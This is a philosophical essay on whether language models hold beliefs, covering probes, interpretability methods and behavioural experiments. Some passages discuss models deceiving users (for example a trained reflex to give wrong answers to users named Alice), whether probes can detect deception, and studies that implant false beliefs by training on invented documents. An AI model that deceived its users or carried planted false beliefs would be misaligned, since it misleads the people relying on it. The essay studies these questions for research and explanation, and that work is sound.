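The most common tool for reading beliefs out of a network is a probe. Researchers run many labelled sentences through the model, record its activations at some stage of the computation, and train a classifier to tell the true sentences from the false ones. Activations are the numbers the model produces as it works. If x is the list of activations for a sentence, a simple probe computes

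p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

and treats p as the probability that the model takes the sentence to be true. Training chooses the numbers w and b.

A probe's perfect accuracy on its training sentences can be meaningless. If each sentence gives 10,000 activations and there are 5,000 sentences, a probe can almost always sort them perfectly even if someone assigned the labels by tossing a coin. Its accuracy only begins to count as evidence when it also works on sentences it wasn't trained on. Even then, the activations might contain the information without the model using it.

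Changing the activations is a better test. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and found that probes could read from its activations which squares held black or white tiles. When they altered the activations so that the probe's reading of a square changed from black to white, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. The network was evidently using what the probe had detected to choose its moves.

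Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed four requirements, each a matter of degree, for calling an inner state belief-like. Accuracy means the state is mostly right about things the model could be expected to know. Coherence means its values fit together, so a state that gives "Paris is in France" 0.9 should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.1. Uniformity means the same way of reading the state works across subjects. Use means the model relies on the state in working out what to write. Block's table fails the last two, since its entries share nothing that anyone could read in a uniform way and none affects the others.

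Early probes for truth did badly by these standards. In an earlier paper, Herrmann and Levinstein tested two well-known methods and found that probes which did well on plain statements failed on negated ones. This could happen if a probe learned to detect words that often occur together. It would correctly accept "Paris is in France" and reject "Paris is in Japan", but it would also accept "Paris is not in France" and reject "Paris is not in Japan". Herrmann and Levinstein thought that researchers had looked for the wrong thing, and that models could still have beliefs and track the truth as a means of predicting text.

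Another problem is that researchers train probes on what is true, but a model's beliefs may be false. If a model wrongly takes Sydney to be the capital of Australia, training a probe to mark that sentence false trains it away from what the model believes. Researchers can train the probe on facts that the model almost certainly has right and then test it on the model's mistakes, but they need some other evidence of what those mistakes are. A superhuman interpreter would know many more truths than we do and so have more labelled sentences, but it would face the same difficulty.

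Editing a model gives mixed results as well. Meng and colleagues located the part of a language model that mattered most when it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and adjusted it to produce "Rome". The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, so the change affected more than one sentence. But Chalmers notes that when given "Rome has a tower called", it did not answer with the Eiffel Tower. So the model is somewhere between Block's table, where an edit changes one answer, and a person who came to believe that the tower was in Rome, who would say so whichever way round the question was put.

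Herrmann and Levinstein had a practical reason for looking inside. They wrote in 2024 that language models gave little behavioural evidence because they only produced text, and that betting, the usual way to measure a person's confidence, was useless with something that couldn't receive the winnings. Agents that book flights and edit files now provide much more behaviour to go on, so we can rely less on inner evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein also required a belief-like state to be useful to us, which excluded any state that played the role of belief in a model but that people could not easily interpret or measure. That is sensible for engineers, but it makes the standard depend on the observer. A superhuman interpreter might easily read a state that we can't, and would then count it as belief-like when we would not.

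### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a method that doesn't require anyone to label sentences as true or false. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation changes in response to a small change in each input. The lens measures an activation's average effect on the model's eventual output across many contexts, and so picks out the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize" (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026).

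The researchers, who work at the AI company Anthropic, argue that these representations form something like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists find in the brain, a small set of contents that, unlike most processing, is available for report and deliberate reasoning. Dehaene and Naccache, whose theory of the brain inspired the comparison, place the reportable part in a band of intermediate layers, which are successive stages of the computation (*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, 2026). Whether this amounts to consciousness is a separate question from whether the model has beliefs.

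The finding is encouraging for Fodor's side because it suggests that a model has a distinct set of inner states that play a special part in what it writes and how it reasons. But a concept that is ready to come out as a word is not yet a belief. If *Burundi* and *south* are both available, the model may be about to say that Burundi is to the south, deny it, or repeat the user's question. Chalmers makes the same point about *kill* and *humans*.

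The lens is also designed to find whatever leads to words, so it will tend to find things that words fit. Churchland described the same problem in people. He called what a person says a one-dimensional projection of a four- or five-dimensional "solid", which is the real state of the brain. We can learn something true about an object from its shadow, but very different objects can cast the same shadow. An interpreter that could follow the whole computation would not be limited to the part that is ready for speech, and might regard that part as we regard a shadow.

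### A regularity without a single cause

If researchers search a model thoroughly and find no inner state that corresponds to some belief, that may not show that the belief is absent. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with an example from chess. In a discovered attack, a player moves one piece out of the way so that another piece behind it threatens something. A program that searches ahead through possible moves may use discovered attacks often enough for an opponent to prepare for them, but nothing in the program need correspond to discovered attacks. Each time, the search finds that the move leads to the best result.

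Dennett had made much the same point in the 1970s with the example of a chess program. The designer of a rival program complained that it "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful and accurate, although the program contained no such instruction for even a perfect syntactoscope to find.

The example shows that a probe has to pick up some mechanism, or at least some trace, that is present every time if it is to work on new cases. Smith and colleagues compare this with interrogating people, which works to the extent that liars tend to be under stress, even though people can lie calmly. They ask whether a model that deceives people has anything comparable inside it. They guess that the simpler kinds of deception, such as a trained reflex to give wrong answers to users called Alice, depend on separate mechanisms with little in common. If so, a probe trained on one would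 miss the others.

They don't think that language models work much like a chess program's search, and offer the example only to prove that regular behaviour without a common cause is possible. They side with Dennett in general, so on their view an explicit inner representation might be enough for a belief but isn't necessary. This is awkward for their own subject, because a model could be deceiving people in the full sense and still have no inner state that would let a probe detect it.

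The example means that a superhuman interpreter needs to do more than examine each part of a system. To find out about the discovered attacks, the interpreter would have to look at many games and notice what they have in common.

### Churchland's better pattern

Churchland regarded our ordinary explanations in terms of beliefs and desires as a theory that could be false, though he called them "a marvelous intellectual achievement" and thought their success in predicting other people unsurpassed. In a 1981 paper he complained that this theory had hardly advanced since the ancient Greeks and explained little about sleep or mental illness. He expected neuroscience to produce something so clearly superior that everyone would adopt it, except perhaps in daily life. Scientists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston and later decided that there was no such thing. On Churchland's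 view, called eliminative materialism, they may decide the same about beliefs.

Dennett called this a hunch. A detailed enough description of the brain is bound to account for more of what people do than talk of beliefs can. But at the limit that description is a list of everything, like the bit map of a frame, and people don't give up a convenient summary for a list. Philosophers who urge us to stop believing in tables and chairs because only particles exist have had the same trouble persuading people. A rival description would replace talk of beliefs only if it were easy and general enough for people to use. Dennett agreed that one might turn up, and offered to discuss odds with anyone who wanted to bet on it.

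So far, researchers who study language models have given Dennett little reason to regret the offer. They already have the equivalent of the complete description that neuroscientists lack, yet they still talk about beliefs. Smith and colleagues give an everyday programming example of a mistake that nobody would try to find by reading the weights: a user realises that Gemini, Google's model, *thinks* he is using one software tool when he is using another, and corrects it in his next request.

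Researchers have begun to find better descriptions of a model's internal state than a list of its activations. A sparse auto-encoder is a second network that re-describes the activations as a short list of active features chosen from a large dictionary. Chalmers discusses a 2024 study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, in which the largest dictionary had 34 million features, with only about 100 active at a time. Listing the active features takes about 2,000 bits, leaving out how strongly each is active. If the model has 10,000 activations at that point and each takes 16 bits, listing them would take 160,000 bits, about eighty times as many. The features lose some detail, but one of them responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers increased it, the model kept bringing up the bridge.

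A person can't do much with a description that takes 2,000 bits per token, while "it thinks the meeting is on Tuesday" takes a few dozen. But Dennett's reply to Churchland depends on how easy a description is to use, which varies with the user. An interpreter that could take in thousands of features at a glance might find the longer description convenient, and might then use it in place of beliefs, as Churchland expected us to do. This is a weakness in Dennett's reply when the question is about superhuman interpreters, but it doesn't show that belief would turn out like phlogiston. Phlogiston failed to explain burning, since some things gain weight when they burn. By Dennett's own account of Jones and Brown, a more detailed pattern can outperform a simpler one without making the simpler one unreal.

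The detailed description may also leave something out. Chalmers accepted that an account of a system's algorithm will often predict it better than talk of beliefs and goals. But he thought such an account would be hard for people to follow, would not explain why the system acted as it did, and might miss generalisations. The first objection wouldn't apply to a superhuman interpreter. The others are close to Bennett's argument about grouping, which applies even to someone who knows every detail.

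### New words for old ones

We could add to our vocabulary without throwing it out. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and machines have different concepts and that we will need new words to talk about what machines do. They say a good new word is general enough to reuse and precise enough to be informative. Dennett asked for much the same from an alternative to talk of beliefs.

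The 2024 study gives some support to the idea that our words don't fit everything in a model. According to Chalmers, people could interpret just under half of the features in the large dictionary, though that figure is uncertain because Claude did the interpreting. Some of the rest may be by-products of the method, and others may be concepts that the model uses and we lack. An interpreter that knew more than we do would be better able to tell them apart.

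A new word, like a pattern, is justified only if it saves more bits than it takes to define. If a word takes 1,000 bits to define and saves 20 bits per use, it produces a net saving only after fifty uses. A word for something that happens in every model would reach fifty uses almost at once, but a word for one model's odd habit might never do so. A superhuman interpreter watching millions of conversations would reach fifty uses for many more words than we would, so it would probably have a much larger vocabulary for AI systems than any human researcher.

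Needing new words to describe a machine doesn't settle whether we would still use the word "belief", because the new words might name what the machine thinks about rather than replace "thinks". Imagine a chess program that rates positions highly when they have some feature no human player has ever named. If we call the feature *zeb*, we can say that the program thinks the position is zeb and wants to keep it that way. Experiments in which machines produce or use new concepts mostly add words of this kind. Chalmers allowed for the same possibility when he wrote that a thought log might need new notation for propositions that none of our sentences express.

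Having to drop "thinks" itself would be a bigger change. Chalmers expected that people would refine the word, perhaps replacing belief with several more exact notions, some of which wouldn't require a mind. He also warned that psychological principles that hold for people may not hold for AI systems. But he thought almost any revision would keep the principle that a system tends to do what would achieve its goals if its representation of the world were correct. If an interpreter's new terms still fit that principle, it would be hard to say that the interpreter had eliminated belief and goals instead of improving on our words for them. Churchland's prediction would come true only if the interpreter's best description of AI systems did not separate goals from representations of the world, and nothing in it captured how a system takes things to be.

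## Whether attributing beliefs predicts what language models do

Dennett's reply to the Martians works for an AI system only if the system's behaviour has the pattern he found in human behaviour. If nobody could predict a language model's answers by reasoning about what it believes, the Martians would miss nothing by ignoring its beliefs. The flight agent that thinks the meeting is on Tuesday is an invented case, so we need experiments to find out whether attributing beliefs to real models predicts what they do.

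### Sixteen questions about one patient

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model reads a short profile of a patient from an American health survey, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to identify the hidden werewolves, and the unknown is whether a particular player is one. In the third, it reads the materials of a social science experiment that compared two groups, and the unknown is which group gave the higher average response.

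They asked the model 16 questions about each case. Three of them ask how likely the unknown is, as a number, on a five-point scale, and as a choice between ranges. The other thirteen ask for a decision. One simply asks, for example, whether to recommend that the patient be screened. The remaining twelve form four sets of three, and each set puts the same problem in three ways:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 10%.
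- Accept or decline a bet that gains nine points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a sick patient is nine times as bad as screening a healthy one.

Someone who thinks the probability is p expects to gain 9p − (1 − p) points from the bet, which is positive when p is above 10%. So a person who cares only about expected points should say yes to all three or no to all three.

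If the model has a degree of belief about the patient, a single number should account for all sixteen answers. Smolin and Wilder called this number z and put it between 0 and 1. They assumed that the chance P of a "yes" to decision j depends on z as follows:

log[P / (1 − P)] = α_j + β_j · log[z / (1 − z)], with β_j > 0

Each question has its own α_j and β_j, which are the same for every patient, while z varies by patient. α_j and β_j determine the threshold, the value of z at which the model is equally likely to answer yes or no. β_j also determines how sharply the model's choices change around the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10%. If β_j is 1, the model answers yes 69% of the time when z is 20% and 32% of the time when z is 5%, so its choices are only loosely connected to its belief. If β_j is 4, the figures are 96% and 5%.

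The formula has to be this rigid because a number with enough decimal places could encode any set of sixteen answers, given a complicated enough decoding rule. Here a higher z can only make "yes" more likely. Describing one model in one domain takes just 44 fitted numbers, plus a z for each case.

Smolin and Wilder estimated the 44 numbers from four-fifths of the cases. For the remaining fifth, they inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. In one test they used the three likelihood answers to predict the thirteen decisions, and in another they did the reverse.

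The predictions were scored by concordance and R². Concordance is the proportion of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. R² is the proportion of the squared error that the predictions remove, compared with always guessing the average answer to that question. For the most capable models, concordance was 0.8 to 0.95 and R² was 60 to 90%. Both were much lower for weaker models and broadly rose with general ability.

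One worry about the compression test is that "it nearly always says yes" might describe a model as well as attributing beliefs to it does. The R² figures show otherwise, since that description amounts to guessing the average, and the beliefs predict the model's answers much better. But concordance isn't the proportion of answers predicted correctly, so these results don't directly show how many bits the beliefs would save.

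### Predicting answers of a new kind

A critic could say that the fitted numbers α_j and β_j do most of the work, since the observer has already seen how the model answers each question. Smolin and Wilder therefore tried a stricter version. They used the same α and β for all twelve of the matched decisions and put the threshold τ that the question implies, such as 10%, into the formula:

log[P / (1 − P)] = α + β · (log[z / (1 − z)] − log[τ / (1 − τ)])

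This version uses two numbers instead of the earlier version's 24. It was fitted to two ways of putting the problem, such as thresholds and bets, and used to predict the third. The same test was run across domains, and then across both at once. For the most capable models, the predictions still ranked cases almost perfectly and had an R² of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. For weaker models, they were much less accurate than before.

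An observer who has watched a strong model bet on kidney disease and werewolves can infer from its other answers what it believes about a social science experiment, and then predict a kind of decision she has never seen it make. This result from real systems supports Dennett's claim that the intentional stance is less accurate than the physical and design stances but applies more widely.

The strongest model mostly applied the threshold that the question gave, but weaker models often had a different threshold when the same problem was reworded. In particular, many needed a higher degree of belief before they would accept a bet. Smolin and Wilder concluded that it is useful to count even these models as having degrees of belief, because their answers still vary systematically with z, but that the models may not hold those beliefs as probabilities. Similarly, a person may be fairly sure that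 it will rain without being able to say what odds she would accept.

For the best models, asking for the probability as a number gave more than 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. An observer can therefore usually learn such a model's degree of belief by asking for it directly.

### A contest without a Martian

Answering the Martian question also requires comparing predictions from beliefs with the best predictions that do without them, which Smolin and Wilder did not do. Besides the average answer, they compared their method only with two more flexible versions of it, one with a less rigid curve and one with two hidden numbers instead of one. Neither predicted noticeably better, which is evidence that a second number is not needed, but both versions still include the belief. Smolin and Wilder suggest that predicting answers in new domains and for new ways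 of presenting a problem is beyond a typical statistical predictor, but they didn't test one.

There are at least three ways someone could try to predict the model's answers without attributing beliefs to it. The first would predict the model's decisions directly from the facts in the patient's profile. Each profile has only about a dozen facts, so this might work very well for kidney disease, but it would be useless for Werewolf, which would need its own predictor. The second would predict each answer from the other fifteen, with no hidden number in between. It would need many more fitted numbers, and it couldn't predict a new kind of question. The third is a copy of the model. No prediction based on beliefs could be more accurate, but the copy would need new runs for every new question.

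Doing well on the test also doesn't require much of a mind. A simple program could pass perfectly by adding up a patient's risk factors, turning the total into a probability and comparing it with the threshold in the question. Dennett could accept that such a program has a belief or two, as a thermostat does, and say that the language model has far more because it does the same for werewolves and opinion surveys. Someone who thinks belief takes more than this will want other evidence.

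The problems were also quite artificial. Every question named the unknown, which had only two possible values, and most questions also gave the model its goal. The experiment therefore shows little about what models want, or about how well attributing beliefs predicts what an agent does over hours of work. The researchers also left out cases where a model did not answer in the required format. This removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B but hardly any for the strongest models.

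### Saying one thing and doing another

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues, including Wilder, looked for gaps between what models say they believe and what they do. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, they asked the same model to diagnose the patient or decline to. They tested GPT-5 with a lot of reasoning and with very little, DeepSeek R1, and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks.

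One of their tests checks whether a model's stated probability includes all the information about the patient that affects its decision. For example, a model may give many patients a 20% chance of heart disease. If the ones it diagnoses turn out to be ill more often than the ones it doesn't, its decisions contain information that its stated probability left out. This happened in all 16 combinations of model and task, though the gap was usually small. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 5 or 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama.

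Another test is whether the model's choices move steadily in one direction as its stated probability rises. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. Six were borderline, and only Llama's choices about feverish children clearly failed.

These failures count against taking a model's word for what it believes, but they are weaker evidence that it has no beliefs. A doctor may pick out sick patients better than her stated probabilities suggest, and we would say that she knows more than she can put into words. Yamin and colleagues limited this defence by assuming that what an agent wants can depend on its action and on whether the patient is ill, but not on the rest of the patient's profile. Otherwise one could explain any behaviour by saying that the agent wanted to do just that with that patient, which is no better than saying that the lectern stays put because it wants to.

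Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found larger gaps between stated beliefs and bets in seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked each model for the probability of future events in questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed it the market's odds and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. Each model chose the side favoured by its own stated probability at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often chose the opposite side more than half the time. Six of the seven had bet on the right side every time in a warm-up with a fair coin, so they could do this sort of task.

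The models may have changed their minds when they saw the market's odds, but that need not change which side they should bet on. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely and sees that the market puts it at 40% might lower her estimate to 50%, but she should still bet that it will happen, because 50% is above 40%. A likelier explanation is that a model bets on whatever it expects to happen. If it thinks an event is 30% likely and the market puts it at 10%, it should bet on the event because the odds are generous, even though the event probably won't occur. Bets on a fair coin would not reveal this mistake, since neither side is more likely. If this is the explanation, an observer could still predict the bets from the model's beliefs, provided she also knew that it misunderstood odds. The models bet much the same way when Pal and colleagues gave them a different goal, so something fairly stable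 lay behind the bets.

They also let models look up the answer to a trivia question if they were unsure. Most models searched somewhat more often when their confidence was low, but for some there was no connection. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar failure. The models' stated confidence was often a good guide to whether they were right, but they went on answering when the penalty for mistakes was so high that they should have declined. An observer could explain this by saying that the models had the right beliefs but wanted to answer more than they wanted to avoid the penalty. Training could well produce such a desire, but if she invents a new desire for every failure, she will never find out whether she was wrong about the beliefs.

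The results of Pal and colleagues seem to conflict with those of Smolin and Wilder partly because the tests differ. Smolin and Wilder's main test lets each question have its own threshold, so a model that bets only at far better odds than it should can still score well if it is more willing to bet when its belief is stronger. Pal and colleagues counted every bet on the wrong side as a failure. The models also differ, since Pal and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, and Smolin and Wilder found that framing effects had largely disappeared in the strongest model they tested in 2026.

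*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that the probabilities models state in separate conversations also often break the rules of probability. For example, the probabilities of all the possible outcomes might not add up to one, or two descriptions of the same event might get different figures. Stronger models were mostly consistent within a single conversation. Models also failed to revise their probabilities accurately as evidence came in when they did not reason step by step. Smolin and Wilder cite *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) among the papers arguing that models' beliefs are incoherent in this sense. However, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?* found that larger and more capable models came closer to the correct rule for revising beliefs, even before any training as chatbots.

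People break these rules too, and we still attribute beliefs to them. The rules may also matter less than they seem to, because Dennett's test is about predicting behaviour, which makes the fit between beliefs and decisions more important than consistency among beliefs. Yamin and colleagues found that models whose decisions fitted their stated probabilities well did not necessarily give probabilities that were consistent with one another.

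### Cakes at 450 degrees

An observer who knows a person's beliefs can predict what she will do in very different situations. Researchers can test this in models by giving them a new belief and seeing how far its effects spread. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false claims, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450 °F (the usual temperature is 350 °F). They tried three methods on Llama 3.3 70B: telling the model the claim in its prompt, editing the weights that seemed to store the fact, and training it further on 40,000 invented articles, textbook pages and other documents that assumed the claim was true.

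They then gave the model tasks that never mentioned the claim. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on oven temperature because hotter ovens wear out sooner. Both the prompt and the invented documents usually changed the answers to fit the false claim, but editing the weights did not do so reliably.

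In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. The model that had only read the claim in its prompt often gave it up, while the model trained on the documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), a later study, added training that taught models to accept whatever facts their prompt contained. It reports that this worked better than a plain prompt, but that the models still gave up the beliefs when challenged.

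For the cake claim, "it thinks cakes bake at 450" predicts the oven code, the safety rules, the budget and how the model will argue. A Martian who calculated each of these separately would have no reason to expect them to go together. These behaviors are also hard to explain as repetitions of what some person believed. Lederman and Mahowald discuss the idea that language models, like photocopiers or printing presses, only pass on what people have written. Here another AI model wrote the documents, and nobody involved believed them. A defender of the idea could still say the model passes on what the documents say, although they were not written as instructions for programming an oven.

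Training was less effective at implanting claims that contradict basic science. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law, the model used the false law to solve physics problems. But when shown a passage stating the false law and asked what was wrong with it, the model could identify the mistake. An observer who attributes belief in either law to the model will make wrong predictions. She would do better to say that it uses one law when calculating and the other when checking, but that describes two habits more than a belief. Similarly, a strict probe could still distinguish most of the implanted claims from true ones, but not the most plausible.

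### Why it is easier with a dog

Smith and colleagues compare language models with animals to explain why it is so difficult to attribute beliefs and intentions to models, especially in simple conversations. They describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. They suggest watching what it does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, it is probably not thinking about what its owner believes.

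This experiment makes sense because we already know roughly what a dog wants. An animal's behaviour reveals its beliefs only when we know its goals, since a dog that ignores a bowl of food might not have noticed it or might not be hungry. It is much less clear what a language model wants. It may want to help the user, please them, or say what a helpful assistant would say, or it may want nothing. If it recommends a kidney test for a healthy man of seventy, it may overestimate his risk or be especially keen to avoid missing a case. Smolin and Wilder avoided this problem by stating the costs in the question, and Yamin and colleagues by using tests that work whatever the model wants. Neither solution is available to someone who observes a model's behaviour outside such experiments.

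A dog's beliefs also stay much the same while we test them. Rephrasing a command doesn't make the dog stop believing that there is a garden. But a model's beliefs may change with the text it is given, so an experimenter who changes the prompt to test a belief may replace the belief instead. Smith and colleagues show that some prompts seem to do this.

Finally, an animal's actions are usually separate from its signals, so we can check one against the other. If a monkey gives the leopard call and then strolls about on the ground, we doubt that it believes there is a leopard. In a chat, everything a model does is writing. Even the "decisions" in the kidney experiment are lines of text that choose option A or B, and no patient goes for a test. When a model declines to screen someone it has just called high-risk, we could say that its action contradicts its words, or equally that it has written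 two inconsistent sentences. Agents make the check easier, because a tool call that buys a ticket has effects that a sentence about buying a ticket does not.

### Model, instance or persona

An observer who finds that attributing a belief predicts a set of answers well still has to say what has the belief. Smolin and Wilder took their definition of belief from *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), an interpretationist guide by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. The definition doesn't specify where one system ends and another begins. The candidates include the base model, a single instance of it, and something in between, such as the model while it plays a particular character. An interpretationist can apply the definition to each.

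Smolin and Wilder did this for models and instances. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write out their reasoning about a case five separate times, without committing to a number. They then continued each piece of reasoning five times, asking for a probability, which gave 25 answers for each of 30 cases in each domain. The reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variance in the answers. If only the weights and the facts of the case mattered, answers that followed the same reasoning would be no more alike than answers that followed different reasoning.

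This is half of the variance among answers about the same case, not half of all the differences between answers. If a model's estimates for one patient have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, estimates that follow the same reasoning would have a standard deviation of about seven. Reasoning that leans one way shifts everything after it, so an observer who has read it can predict the answer better.

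In a second version, they asked all sixteen questions after each piece of reasoning. Beliefs inferred from one instance predicted another instance's answers to some extent, but they usually predicted the first instance's own answers better, sometimes by a lot. So the belief depends partly on the weights and partly on the conversation. For their main results, they had put each question to a new instance, so the inferred belief was what the sixteen instances had in common, which for a strong model was a great deal.

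The experiment did not include personas, but someone could tell a model to answer as an anxious doctor, infer z from some of those answers, and see whether z predicts the doctor's other answers better than the model's answers out of character. It probably would, just as knowing Othello's beliefs helps us predict an actor's lines. But we need to know the actor's own beliefs to predict what he will do when the fire alarm rings. The prompted model that gave 450 °F as the baking temperature until somebody argued with it may be more like the actor than like someone who has changed her mind.

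Whether a model is lying can depend on whether its beliefs belong to the weights or to a particular instance. Suppose a model says in one conversation that cakes bake at 350 °F and in another, after reading a persuasive prompt, that they bake at 450 °F. If beliefs belong to the weights, the second answer contradicts what the model believes and looks like a lie, but if they belong to the instance, it may be an honest mistake. Smith and colleagues warn that experiments meant to produce deception may sometimes produce such honest mistakes, and an interpreter who attributed beliefs only to the weights would wrongly count them as lies.

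## What existing machine interpreters do

In all these experiments, people supplied the idea of belief, as Smolin and Wilder did when they put the degree of belief z into their formula. A machine that had to find its own way of predicting AI systems might come up with something like belief or something quite different.

### A network that watched other agents

The clearest case is ToMnet, a neural network that learned to predict simple computer agents by watching them, described in *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018). (Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean our ability to work out what others believe, want and intend.) ToMnet saw only agents moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured objects, and no text. It had to predict where each agent would go next and which object it would take.

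In one experiment each agent had a favourite object, but a fifth of the agents also received a heavy penalty for every step, so they usually took the nearest object. After watching an agent walk a long way to an orange object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would head for the orange object in a new grid, wherever it started. After watching an agent take a nearby green object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would generally take whatever was close.

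The researchers also adapted a test that psychologists use with children. A child watches Sally put a toy in a box, and then Anne moves the toy without Sally knowing. A child who understands that people can be wrong expects Sally to look in the first box. In the grid version, an agent saw its favourite blue object but had to reach a star before going back for it. When it reached the star, the objects sometimes swapped places. The agent could see only two squares in each direction, so if it was further than that from the blue object, it missed the swap and headed back to where the object had been. ToMnet could see the whole grid, so it had to separate what it could see from what the agent could see.

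ToMnet mostly succeeded. It predicted that the agent would return to the old spot if the swap happened out of the agent's view, and that the agent would be much less likely to turn back if the swap happened in view. But ToMnet wrongly expected distant swaps to have some effect on agents that could not have noticed them. The same pattern appeared even when ToMnet had never seen a swap during training, so it can't just have memorised what agents do after one.

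Learning to ignore whatever an agent can't see wouldn't explain this, because the agent was heading for a place it couldn't see, where it had seen the blue object earlier. ToMnet had to take account of what the agent had seen in the past, which comes close to attributing to it the belief that the blue object is still there.

ToMnet summarised each agent's past behaviour in a short list of numbers. When the list had eight numbers, Rabinowitz and colleagues could hardly make out any structure in it. After they added a penalty for storing information, two of the numbers encoded the agent's type, two encoded its favourite object, and four went unused. In another experiment, with agents that could see different distances, two numbers encoded how far an agent could see and three encoded its favourite object. ToMnet was never given the words "see" and "want", but under the penalty it represented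 seeing and wanting separately. This fits the idea that talk of beliefs and desires suits observers with limited capacity.

The penalty also revealed a pattern the researchers hadn't known about. Agents that could see but had no memory fell into two groups, one that explored by following the wall on its left and one that followed the wall on its right. This pattern describes the agents' habits, not their beliefs. ToMnet had learned something like the design stance for these agents and something closer to the intentional stance for agents with memory.

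In a last experiment, the researchers did use the idea of belief. They trained the agents to report where they took each object to be, and ToMnet to predict those reports from the agents' movements. ToMnet did this well, but people had provided the category of belief. The researchers also doubted that the method would scale, since it needs access to others' beliefs.

Later work has made the tests harder and the conclusions less certain. *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* (2023) gave the observer a memory and set it a false-belief test in which it had to recall what the agent had seen on its last visit to each area. In *Cognitive Machine Theory of Mind*, the observer was an existing model of how people make decisions from experience, and it also passed a false-belief test. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025)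 reported that a successor called ToMnet-N predicted agents' paths accurately, but probably by recognising patterns from its training data. About a tenth of that data consisted of false-belief cases. That objection is weaker against the 2018 network, which did as well without having seen any swaps.

### A model of human choices

Other machines predict people. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 70B trained further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. Centaur reads the instructions and what a participant has done so far, and gives a probability for each possible next choice.

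The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored each prediction by −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, so lower scores are better. Centaur averaged 0.44, which is equivalent to giving the actual choice a probability of 64%. The original Llama averaged 0.58 (56%), and the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks averaged 0.56 (57%). Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also did better on some experiments that were not in its training, such as a game about magic carpets whose original version was about spaceships.

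The gain is small, however, by the compression test. Centaur saves about 0.19 bits per choice compared with the specialised models, or about two million bits over all ten million choices. Training added about 105 million weights to Llama, which take up about 1.7 billion bits at 16 bits each. The savings would exceed the size of these weights only after about nine billion choices. Centaur may still be very useful, but its accuracy is no reason to think that it contains a short description of how people choose.

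Critics doubt that Centaur explains anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it is becoming a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms and would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, argue that its understanding of instructions is fundamentally limited. According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, they think it learned statistical shortcuts and does not respond to what the questions mean. Sceptics in a news story by O'Grady (2025) pointed out that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can and has superhuman reaction times.

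Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that predicting one choice at a time can also be misleading. Suppose a woman plays two slot machines, and halfway through the game the worse machine becomes the better one. The rule "she will do what she did last time" is right on almost every turn, but a program that played by this rule would never switch machines. When the researchers let Centaur play such a game by itself, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs it never switched. Someone who says "she thinks the left machine pays better" expects her to switch once it stops paying, but the rule does not predict the switch.

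Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play by itself. On a task that tests how much people explore when they have more turns left, it earned about as many points as people and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that on the same task, the number of turns did not affect Centaur's choices the way it affects people's. The two studies used different measures, so their results do not flatly contradict each other, but they leave it unclear how closely Centaur resembles a person.

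Centaur's makers defend it as a guide to better theories. In a case study, they used its predictions to improve a model of how people make decisions and concluded that people combine several rules of thumb, but they wrote that explanation themselves. Centaur also can't show whether a machine would come up with the idea of belief on its own, because it was built from Llama, which had already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

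### Chess ideas without names

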